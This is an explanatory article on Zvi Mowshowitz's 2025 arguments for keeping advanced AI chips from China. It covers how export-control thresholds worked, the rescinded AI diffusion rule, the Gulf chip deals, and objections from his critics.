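# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI chip export controls and China in 2025

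## The chips, the rules and the commentator

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence week by week. In 2025 he argued repeatedly that the United States should keep its most advanced AI chips from China. US policy changed several times that year. The government issued a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world and then dropped it. It stopped sales of one chip to China, then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue, and in December approved sales of a much stronger one. It did this through export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad or forbid the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

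### The newsletter and its author

Mowshowitz took an unusual route to AI policy. He earned a mathematics degree at Columbia, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company that closed in 2015. He was inducted into the Magic Hall of Fame in 2007. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose and largely online movement that focused early on the dangers of advanced AI. He also founded Balsa Research, a small think tank that works on shipping law, housing and environmental review.

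The newsletter usually has five posts a week, all free to read, and centers on a numbered weekly roundup. *AI #100* (2025), from January, has twenty-five sections, many with recurring titles such as "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" (on what the systems are useful for), "The Quest for Sane Regulations" (on policy) and "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". He quotes other people's posts and articles at length and answers them, sometimes in a paragraph and sometimes in a rude half-line. He gives subjects too big for the roundup their own posts. In May 2025 he wrote one to rebut, claim by claim, what the White House was saying about chip exports. In April 2026 Mowshowitz delayed that week's roundup in *Don't Worry About the Vase* by a day because of the argument over an interview with Nvidia's chief executive.

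He calls himself a journalist, but tells readers that he cannot fully check facts at the speed he works and that he trims quotations without marking the cuts. *AI #111*, from April 2025, led with a report by the broadcaster NPR that the White House had shelved restrictions on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China, after the company's chief executive attended a dinner at President Trump's Florida club. Mowshowitz treated this as a calamity. But according to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, the government sent Nvidia a letter restricting the H20 on 9 April, the date of the NPR report. The roundups are a very good source for what he thought in a given week, but a less reliable one for what the government was doing.

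Mowshowitz's interest in chips comes from his larger fear that AI will end in catastrophe for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "die". That autumn, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, the podcast's host Nathan Labenz asked him for his "p(doom)", the probability he gives to such a catastrophe. He stayed at about 70%, and thought such a number should be given to only one significant figure. If anything, he said, his estimate had risen. He thought it was good news that human-level AI looked a little further off. But he also saw signs that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes models less inclined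 to do what people want, and he thought Nvidia had largely captured the US government on export controls. Chip policy therefore directly affects his estimate of the risk, though he does not think an American superintelligence would be safe either.

He also owns Nvidia shares, which he disclosed in the May 2025 post while proposing that the government buy any chips left unsold because of the export rules. Nvidia was lobbying for the right to sell to China, so if the company was right about its own interests, his shares gave him a financial reason to oppose the position he took.

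### Why the chips matter, and for what

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Running it means multiplying grids of those weights by other numbers an enormous number of times. The general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer is poorly suited to this work. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does the same simple operation on many pieces of data at once, which is what multiplying grids requires. In 2017 Nvidia specialised its GPUs further for AI by adding units that multiply two four-by-four grids in a single step. Each unit performs 64 multiply-and-add operations per tick of the chip's clock, while a standard Nvidia core performs one.

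Nvidia dominates the AI chip market. It designs the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, the software framework most AI developers use to run its chips, and switching to another company's chips means giving up CUDA. The difficulty of switching is much of what people mean by the American "tech stack", the chips, software, cloud services and models regarded as one package.

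Which features of a chip matter most depends on the job. Training builds a model from data by running text through it, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights. Because the text already exists, the chip can process much of it in parallel, and the usual limit is how fast it can do arithmetic. A large training run also uses thousands of chips for weeks, and they must keep exchanging results, so the speed of the connections between them matters too.

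Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, has two phases, which Ma and Patterson (2026) describe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. First the model reads the user's whole prompt at once, a step that resembles training and mostly demands arithmetic from the chip. Then it writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that the chip then does only about two arithmetic operations for each byte fetched.

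Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes, and a chip can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory and perform a thousand trillion operations a second. The chip takes 25 milliseconds to read the weights once, but only about 0.2 milliseconds to perform the roughly 200 billion operations needed for one token. With a single user, it has to read the weights again for every token, so it can write at most 40 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, would nearly double the output, while doubling the arithmetic speed would change almost nothing. Operators reduce the problem by using each reading of the weights to serve many users. But the chip also has to read a separate store of intermediate results for each conversation, and that store grows with the length of the text.

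For this reason, makers of AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, made it in quantity in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled only about every 3.3 years, while their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years.

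When the United States first wrote its controls, training was the obvious concern and inference seemed a secondary, commercial matter. Inference became more important from late 2024, as developers released "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate thought before they answer and so produce far more tokens. Developers also now use inference to build models. They have models generate text to train their successors, and reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many attempts for the training process to score. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that a control aimed only at training chips had therefore missed a growing part of what it takes to build a leading model.

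### The rules up to January 2025

In August 2022 Nvidia told investors that the US government had barred it from exporting its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) uses the company's securities filings to trace the restrictions from then on. On 7 October 2022 the government issued a general rule covering advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

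Rhodium Group calls the Biden administration's approach "freeze-in-place". Export officials had traditionally considered foreign availability, because a control hurts only the seller if the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere. The new policy gave this much less weight. It set a ceiling on what China could buy and kept it fixed as American chips improved. At the doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, three years of progress widens the gap between American chips and a fixed ceiling by a factor of about four.

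To set the ceiling, BIS scored each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992. The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 narrowly met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it to China. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a similar adaptation of the more powerful H100.

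BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection test, so a high enough score was now enough to restrict a chip. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, which stopped sellers from getting around the limit with many small, powerful chips. A lower band of restricted chips now started at a score of 2,400 for most designs. By then, the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled Washington in early 2025, says it trained one of them, V3, on 2,048 H800s.

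Nvidia again designed a chip to fall below the limit. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 2,368. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, described the pattern on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025), an episode of a podcast about China and technology. He said that the government sets a limit and a new chip appears just below it. The H20 differed from earlier chips because Nvidia gave up arithmetic speed, which the rule measured, and fitted the best memory it could get, which the rule did not measure. This made the H20 mediocre for training but very good for inference. Heim said that many Biden officials wanted to act against it but ran out of time.

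The thresholds still had a large effect at the top of the range. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times and calculated that the loosening then under discussion would cut it to 3.54 times.

Two other export rules come up in the disputes of 2025. The first bars even chips below the thresholds from going to China if the buyer will put them in a "supercomputer", which the regulations define by computing power within a given volume. The Institute for Progress calculated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s would qualify. The second, from December 2024, restricted HBM as a separate component but not HBM already mounted on a finished chip. The plan had leaked almost six months earlier, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used the time to stockpile about a year's supply of the memory.

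BIS can also require a licence for a particular export by writing directly to the company, without issuing a general rule. These "is-informed" letters take effect at once, which made them the natural choice when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20.

By the end of 2024, the controls on China itself were fairly elaborate, but they were weaker at stopping it from getting chips through other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the Biden administration's last major measure, the AI diffusion rule, as an attempt to reduce smuggling. The rule sorted the world into three tiers with different access to chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that it also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Mowshowitz greeted the rule in *AI #99* as an attempt to "actually stop China from accessing the compute it needs",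 where "compute" means the computing power available to train and run AI models. A week later he noted that the new president had repealed Biden's executive order on AI but left the diffusion rule in place.

### The people in the argument

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" in 2025 and the official Mowshowitz quarrelled with most. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, made much the same case as Sacks for spreading American technology widely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, met Trump shortly before the administration let the H20 back into China. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, worked for neither the government nor a chip company, but people in the administration and Congress read his argument that China would be less likely to invade Taiwan if it depended on Taiwanese-made chips.

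### The decisions of 2025

- 15 January: the Biden administration publishes the AI diffusion rule.
- 9 April: BIS informs Nvidia by letter that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- May: the Trump administration announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule, and agrees deals for large AI data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
- 14 July: Nvidia announces that the White House has assured it of licences for the H20.
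- August: Trump says that Nvidia will pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.
- Autumn: officials and commentators debate whether Nvidia may sell China the B30A, a cut-down chip from its newer Blackwell generation.
- December: Trump approves sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, with a 25% share for the government.

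## Why he says the race is about who holds the compute

In mid-May 2025, as the Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule, Mowshowitz published *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), a long reply to David Sacks. Both wanted America to win the AI race, but they disagreed about what winning meant. Sacks had complained that the rule hindered the adoption of American technology, and argued that the country that spreads a technology fastest wins. Mowshowitz thought this described a race for chip sales, and that the race over who holds the compute mattered far more.

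### From superintelligence to chips

Mowshowitz starts from the leading AI companies' forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive before Trump's term ends in January 2029, with superintelligence soon after. He says Sacks accepted that forecast. If it is right, he argues, how the world reaches superintelligence will shape everything that follows, and chip market share is trivial by comparison.

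Mowshowitz then argues that compute largely decides who wins the race. One of the main causes he gives for the American lead is that American companies have more and better chips. China has an advantage in electricity. If it could also buy all the chips it wanted, he thinks it could in time overtake the United States in compute.

Mowshowitz thinks the race depends on who uses the chips. America's skill at designing them is valuable because it lets Americans be the ones who run them. He thinks the case for selling chips to China gets this backwards, because the reason to slow down China's chip industry is to keep China from getting the compute that industry would produce. Selling China Nvidia chips so that it makes fewer of its own gives it the compute anyway.

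Mowshowitz wants other countries to use American AI models and services, but he accuses Sacks's side of confusing that with selling them hardware. A Polish bank can pay an American company for ChatGPT while the chips that run it stay in America.

Mowshowitz also considers what happens if superintelligence is a long way off. AI would then be a more ordinary industry, in which market share is worth having. But he thinks the best products would win that share, and making them would still take compute. He therefore concludes that the race is about compute either way, though it is urgent only if superintelligence is near.

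### The case for selling

Sacks, Krishnan, Huang and Thompson argue from how earlier computing platforms succeeded. Developers write software for the hardware they have. Their code and habits build up around it, which makes that hardware more attractive to the next developer. Nvidia's CUDA has had this advantage for many years, and Chinese developers contributed to it. Krishnan pointed out that DeepSeek trained both V3 and r1, its January 2025 reasoning model, on Nvidia chips.

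If Nvidia keeps selling to China, very good Chinese engineers go on improving software for American chips. If it stops, they have to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei gets revenue, large orders and demanding customers who find its faults. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter said customers matter for the factories too, because a struggling chip manufacturer needs several real ones to learn what to fix first. The reader thought a lack of them was a major reason Intel failed to make chips for other companies. Once Huawei's products are good enough for China, Huawei can offer them to everyone else, and the United States would have given up a huge market and gained a global competitor.

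Dependence also gives the seller leverage. A country that runs its AI on American chips will want next year's chips too, and Washington can threaten to refuse them. Thompson makes a version of this argument when he says that dependence would deter an invasion of Taiwan.

Some people on this side also thought the controls had already failed. Sacks cited a *New York Times* essay in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu argued that Chinese technology had improved despite the constraints. Krishnan said that the people who wrote the controls had failed to foresee DeepSeek and had underestimated how many chips China could make.

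Schmidt and Xu had repeated a joke Xu heard in China, that America should sanction China's men's football team to make it play better. "Should we also go break their legs?" Mowshowitz asked. If Chinese companies nearly keep up while short of chips, they would presumably do better with plenty. That is a fair answer to the claim that the controls have failed, but it doesn't address the longer-term worry that a shortage will create a Chinese chip industry that American sales would have held back.

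### How much lock-in is there?

Mowshowitz's main reply to that worry is that AI has very little lock-in. In August 2025, answering Krishnan, he wrote that a user can switch from one model to another in two minutes and that any model can run on any good chip. In a December post, *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, he called the tech stack "a mirage". His example was Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, which uses Nvidia's chips through Microsoft as well as chips made by Amazon and Google. He thinks moving between them reduces efficiency only modestly.

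Anthropic's example shows that a rich company with excellent engineers can do this when its suppliers are keen to help. It is weaker evidence about a Chinese start-up moving to Huawei. Mowshowitz said in August that better and more formal documentation of how low switching costs are was needed, and that he hoped to help produce it. Chinese accounts since then suggest that the costs have been considerable. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese telecommunications research academy, said in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers spend more time adapting their models. Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) reports that most developers had tuned the software that runs large models to CUDA, and that Huawei's side faced "high barriers and slow returns" in adapting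 it.

Training has been harder to move to Chinese chips than inference. Mowshowitz noted reports that DeepSeek's attempts to use Huawei chips had repeatedly caused trouble in its training runs. In June 2026 Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, still found Chinese chipmakers succeeding at inference and struggling with training. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper reported that the company would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on those chips,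 free for anyone to use.

Each side can find some support in this. DeepSeek moved its inference, so China was never going to depend on CUDA forever. But the move took a lot of work, and by giving the results away DeepSeek has made the same move easier for the next Chinese developer. Krishnan's side feared that a shortage of American chips would lead to something like this. It is much harder to say whether more American sales would have prevented it.

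Mowshowitz doesn't believe Huawei would make fewer chips if the controls ended, because China regards chipmaking as a matter of national security and its buyers want more chips than its factories can produce. A 2026 Asia Society commentary supports him on the history, dating China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to 2014, eight years before the first broad AI chip controls. It also reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, pays 40 to 50% more than TSMC to make chips of a comparable generation, and that its yield of usable chips is only about a third of TSMC's. A manufacturer with those problems will make what it can, whatever Nvidia sells. This is good evidence about how many chips China will make, but weaker evidence about how good their software will become, because a lab that can buy Nvidia chips has much less reason to spend its engineers' time on Huawei's.

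The disagreement is probably about timing. Software ecosystems take years to form, so the benefits of keeping China on CUDA would arrive slowly, while China could use the compute as soon as it received the chips. Mowshowitz said that the market-share view makes sense only if AGI will not come within the useful life of today's chips. "I think being confident that AGI won't arrive soon is crazy," he wrote in August, when the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 had led some people to expect slower progress. He agreed that some change in forecasts was reasonable, but one prominent forecaster he cited, Daniel Kokotajlo, still had a median date of 2029. An advantage that matures in the 2030s is of little use if AGI arrives by then, though someone who expects AGI in 2045 could accept everything Mowshowitz says about compute and still favor selling the chips.

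### Is the supply of chips fixed?

Mowshowitz also argues that selling chips to China takes them away from Americans. Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, so in his view each chip sold to China would otherwise have gone to a buyer in America.

In an invented example, the United States holds 10 units of compute and China holds 1, all of it on chips made in China. If supply is fixed and 2 of the American units go to China instead, the United States has 8 and China has 3, and the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1.

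If supply is not fixed, and the 2 units are extra chips that nobody would otherwise have made, the United States keeps its 10, China has 3, and the ratio is about 3.3. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from China's gain, so Mowshowitz's conclusion holds even if he is wrong about supply. It also holds in a fairly extreme version of the opposing case, where the extra chips drive every Chinese chipmaker out of business. China would still have 2 units instead of 1, and the ratio would be 5. But the example covers only one moment. Krishnan's side could reply that without early sales to prevent it, China's 1 unit would have grown to 20 within ten years.

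The assumption matters more for whether a sale leaves American buyers with fewer chips. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted it because different chip factories have separate capacity. If an older production line can't make the best chips, using it to make weaker ones for China takes nothing from American buyers. This objection is weak for the H20, which belongs to the same Nvidia generation as the H200 and comes off the same kind of line. It gets stronger as American buyers move on to newer chips and demand for the older lines falls. Even then, chips of different generations may compete for memory and for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. The Asia Society commentary describes Chinese chip designers queuing behind American orders for TSMC's fabrication and packaging lines.

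The fixed-supply view doesn't easily explain why Nvidia lobbied so hard to sell weaker and less profitable chips in China if it could sell everything at home. Mowshowitz also found this strange. Nvidia may have been thinking about its position in ten years' time, or it may have had capacity that American orders would not have filled.

### DeepSeek as evidence

Much of his evidence that compute holds China back comes from DeepSeek. In May 2025 Mowshowitz estimated that DeepSeek had been four to six months behind even at its closest, though many people had concluded from the release of r1 that China had caught up. The lower figure is the time between OpenAI's September 2024 preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and the release of r1. By December, in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, he had raised his estimate to "likely about eight" months without explaining the change.

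He thinks people misread r1 for several reasons. They compared the roughly $6 million cost of training V3 with OpenAI's entire multibillion-dollar budget. DeepSeek's app was also well made and showed users the model's reasoning, while OpenAI's best models were available only to paying customers. Mowshowitz called r1 a "fast follow", a quick copy of something another company had already shown to be possible. He expected DeepSeek to find it very difficult to keep up as training became more expensive.

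He also says that DeepSeek has repeatedly told the world it lacks compute. Its papers support a narrower claim. In their December 2025 paper on V3.2, in a passage reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations during training. They planned to fix this by using more compute. Mowshowitz took the paper to show that V3.2 could have been far more capable and run far faster if DeepSeek had had more chips. But in that passage the researchers attribute only the knowledge gap to a lack of compute, and they list the number of tokens the model needs to reach an answer as a separate problem. That problem was a real handicap, since one tester quoted by Mowshowitz found that V3.2 wrote about 20,000 tokens per answer at 30 to 40 a second, which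 meant waiting roughly ten minutes. Either more chips or shorter answers would have reduced the wait.

Other Chinese companies have also run short of compute. According to the Asia Society commentary, Zhipu, a Beijing developer, had to cap daily new subscriptions to its coding product at a fifth of their earlier number because demand had overwhelmed its servers.

DeepSeek stayed within a year of the best American models with far less compute, which could mean that compute matters less than Mowshowitz believes. He answers that following is much easier than leading, because a company needs far fewer chips to copy a known result than to reach it first. The record so far fits both explanations, and telling them apart would require a Chinese lab with as many chips as its American rivals.

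### Where Chinese models stand in late 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. DeepSeek's researchers put the model about three to six months behind the frontier in their technical report, which Willison quotes in *DeepSeek V4* (2026). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* included a comment that it felt further behind. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that it was eight months behind.

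The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests with unpublished questions, which developers can't prepare for. On one of these, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On mathematics competition problems, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

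In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. But The Decoder said it was well behind the leading American systems at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI based its own estimate of that ability on a single test with 41 tasks. A White House adviser also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. If Chinese labs keep up this way, chip controls leave a large gap.

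China Daily reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. A gap that small could still represent several months of progress, because when the best models score close to 100%, those months may add only a few points. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

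Mowshowitz was therefore right in 2025 that China had not caught up. His prediction that DeepSeek would struggle to keep pace looks weaker, because the eight-month gap that CAISI measured in 2026 is the same as his own estimate for 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported by The Decoder, estimated that open models, which anyone can download, had narrowed the gap from between six and ten months at the start of 2025 to between four and seven. Others expect the gap to grow. The think tank CFR said in its assessment of V4 that this may already be happening, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, with export controls among the causes. None of this is a clean test of his theory, because Chinese companies were getting American chips throughout the period.

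### Objections from people who share his fears

Some of the sharpest criticism came from readers who also think superintelligence could kill everyone. Mowshowitz had opened the May post by accusing the government of trying to lose the race in the name of winning it, and said the least America could do was try to win. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, called this "a bizarre pair of claims" in a comment on the post. He thought Mowshowitz had made a mistake common among people worried about AI, who see in the abstract that a situation is sliding towards a bad outcome and then get annoyed with anyone who fails to slide. Ngo compared him to the engineer in an old joke who is about to die on a jammed guillotine and points out the fault. He said that urging America to win seemed to be the opposite of what would encourage international cooperation.

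A commenter called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz, saying he was writing for people who think America should hurry to build superintelligence but oppose chip controls, to show them that their own goal requires controls. According to orthonormal, Mowshowitz does not share that goal and supports controls because he thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon.

This defence answers the charge of incoherence, since anyone may argue from an opponent's premises, but it oversimplifies his position. Elsewhere in the same post, Mowshowitz says as his own view that he strongly wants America to lead in the most capable AI, including superintelligence, though he rejects putting the race ahead of human survival. The defence also doesn't address Ngo's practical worry. An official could finish the post more convinced that there is a race to win, and might then support both chip controls and faster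 American development.

Another critic, Thane Ruthenis, offered a possible reply to Ngo's worry. Ruthenis acknowledged that keeping chips in Western hands would make it easier to ban dangerous AI research later, because Western governments could use the supply chain to enforce a ban or to bargain with China. Another writer, who wants an immediate international pause, argued the reverse, on the grounds that China is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority and that the larger America's lead, the more it would have to give up in an equal deal. That writer suggested that the superpowers agreed on nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This is one historical case, but Mowshowitz does not answer it in his post.

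Ruthenis himself welcomed American mistakes if they slowed America down. He thought China was a follower with little wish to race towards AGI, so chips would do less harm there than in American labs, and he would gladly trade an American lead for three more years. Another commenter objected that DeepSeek's founder had set out to overcome China's reluctance to innovate. Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has stayed American gives Ruthenis some support. His argument also depends on Mowshowitz being right that the supply of chips is fixed. If chips for China are made in addition to America's, selling them speeds up China without slowing America, and Ruthenis himself called that kind of mistake "obviously bad".

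Others worried more about war than about AI. A commenter on *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* argued, much as Thompson had about Taiwan, that trade gives both countries a reason to stay at peace, and recalled that the American embargo on Japan came before Pearl Harbor. The writer who wanted a pause argued that restrictions this severe had usually been used to punish outcast states, and that a country treated like an outcast has less to lose by acting like one.

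In the post itself, Mowshowitz had accepted that trade is generally good but treated advanced chips as a special case: "At some point you don't sell your rival ammunition." This argument takes the rivalry as given and does not address whether refusing to sell makes it more dangerous. The embargo comparison is also imperfect, because the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, while China can still buy many less advanced chips from TSMC. But if advanced AI chips are as decisive as Mowshowitz says, Beijing has more reason to see losing them as a threat.

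## Sales to third countries, smuggling and the diffusion rule

Export controls bar sales to China, but a buyer in another country can send the chips there or rent out their computing power over the internet. The Biden administration wrote the diffusion rule largely to close these routes. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the rule and, in the same week, agreed to very large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Mowshowitz feared that the new policy would cause America to lose much of its advantage in compute.

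### What the diffusion rule required

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in the top tier, which consisted of eighteen allies including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit. The bottom tier consisted of China and the other countries under American arms embargoes, and officials would normally refuse them a licence. Every other country was in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, India and the Gulf states. A company's headquarters counted as well as its location, so a Chinese company could not escape the rule by building in Singapore.

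BIS capped the total performance score of the chips that a buyer or country in the middle tier could receive. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so a cap of 790 million allows roughly 50,000 of them.

| How a middle-tier country could get chips | Limit on total score | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country, 2025–27 | 50,000 |
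| Ordinary licences, if its government signed a security agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| A company approved for that country | 633 million at first, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| A company from the top tier approved to build worldwide | 7% of the company's computing power in any one country, 25% across all of them | varies |

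Small orders and chips for approved companies did not count towards a country's limit. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to need no licence. American companies approved to build worldwide had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Because the country limits counted performance, they allowed fewer chips as chips got better. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 on the performance measure, so a country could have bought only about 22,000 of them on ordinary licences.

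Approved companies could not have ties to Chinese military or intelligence services or depend on advanced Chinese AI chips. They had to meet the federal government's standard for sensitive cloud data, keep windows out of their server rooms, guard against tampering and report twice a year how many chips each facility held. A company approved for a single country also had to show how it would prove that its chips were still there.

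The rule was looser about remote access. An approved company could not train the most advanced closed models for a customer based outside the top tier, but it could rent out chips for inference. BIS said it would forbid such rentals only if it put the same restriction on data centres in the United States. Developers now use so much inference to build models that this was a considerable gap.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, they had a year from the rule's publication to meet some of the security standards for data centres and their staff.

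### Mowshowitz's view, and the rescission

Mowshowitz's first reaction to the diffusion rule, in *AI #99*, was mixed. He chose not to read the rule and relied on Bloomberg, the political scientist Henry Farrell and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. He wanted the rule to focus on security and disliked the human rights standards attached to it. He complained that Biden had issued it just before leaving office and without consultation, although the White House said it had spent ten months talking to industry, Congress and allies. He thought the good argument against such a rule was that it might push countries towards China or hurt allies needlessly.

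Mowshowitz agreed with SemiAnalysis that Trump would probably keep the rule, and added that Trump loved to impose such restrictions and then undo them through a deal. Trump did not keep the rule, but the deals soon followed.

Two days before the diffusion rule's compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. It told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. On the same day, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips.

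The complaint about downgrading was fair for some countries. SemiAnalysis had pointed out in January that Brazil, Israel, India and Mexico, which could previously buy freely, would face limits. But it found that the rule in effect raised the status of Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had been under tighter restrictions. So the administration's diplomatic argument was weakest for the countries with which it made its largest deals.

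Critics outside the government had a more strategic objection. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that limits on middle-tier countries would encourage them to build on open models, where China was becoming the leader. The rule could then have helped create the rival technology it was supposed to hold back. This is a real drawback, though a country that uses a free Chinese model still needs chips to run it, and China had few to sell.

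By May, Mowshowitz accepted much of the criticism. He thought several middle-tier countries belonged in the top tier, or in something like a "Tier 1.5" with slightly more supervision, and said moving the remaining NATO members up seemed reasonable. He was also open to a simpler rule, as long as it was enforceable and kept China from buying the chips or using them remotely in quantity. He suggested asking Sacks and other critics of the old rule whether they wanted a better way to prevent this or thought it wasn't worth preventing.

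### The Gulf deals

Mowshowitz analysed the Gulf deals in a post of 20 May, which ChinaTalk reprinted with comments by its host, Jordan Schneider. The UAE and the United States planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that it could support up to 2.5 million B200s, which made it bigger than any other AI project announced by then. Bloomberg reported that 80% of the chips sent to the UAE would go to American companies and 20% to G42, an Emirati AI firm. In Saudi Arabia, the company Humain was to get several hundred thousand of Nvidia's best chips, starting with 18,000.

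If G42 received a fifth of the chips on a full campus, it would have 500,000 B200s. Their combined score would be about 18 billion, more than three times what the diffusion rule would have let one approved company hold in one country by 2027. But the campus would take years to fill, and the government had set no limits beyond 2027.

Mowshowitz distrusted the sums attached to the deals. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but its existing direct investment there was $38 billion and its wealth funds held about $1.9 trillion in total. He said America should count it a win if a smaller promise of $200 billion came true.

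Dylan Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis defended the deals in what Mowshowitz called a robust way. They thought American companies would struggle to finance all the data centres they wanted, and that Gulf money would solve the problem. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, because the big technology companies could borrow very cheaply and already spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He called this a major crux, because if American companies could buy every available chip themselves, Gulf buyers would only be taking chips from them.

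SemiAnalysis also expected the deals to tie the two countries to American technology. Mowshowitz wondered whether the United States would instead come to depend on them, as a bank depends on a customer who owes it enough money. The UAE would be able to cut the power to a large stock of American chips, and he thought the Gulf states might use that to extract concessions.

He found the argument about electricity much stronger. The Gulf could supply power quickly, while American projects waited for permits and grid connections. He accepted that this was valuable but thought it rather crazy to move a strategic asset abroad instead of overruling the permit rules at home. One reader observed that 5 gigawatts is only about 1% of average American electricity use. The United States could therefore probably generate the power, but a data centre needs it in one place and by a firm date, which American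 projects were struggling to secure.

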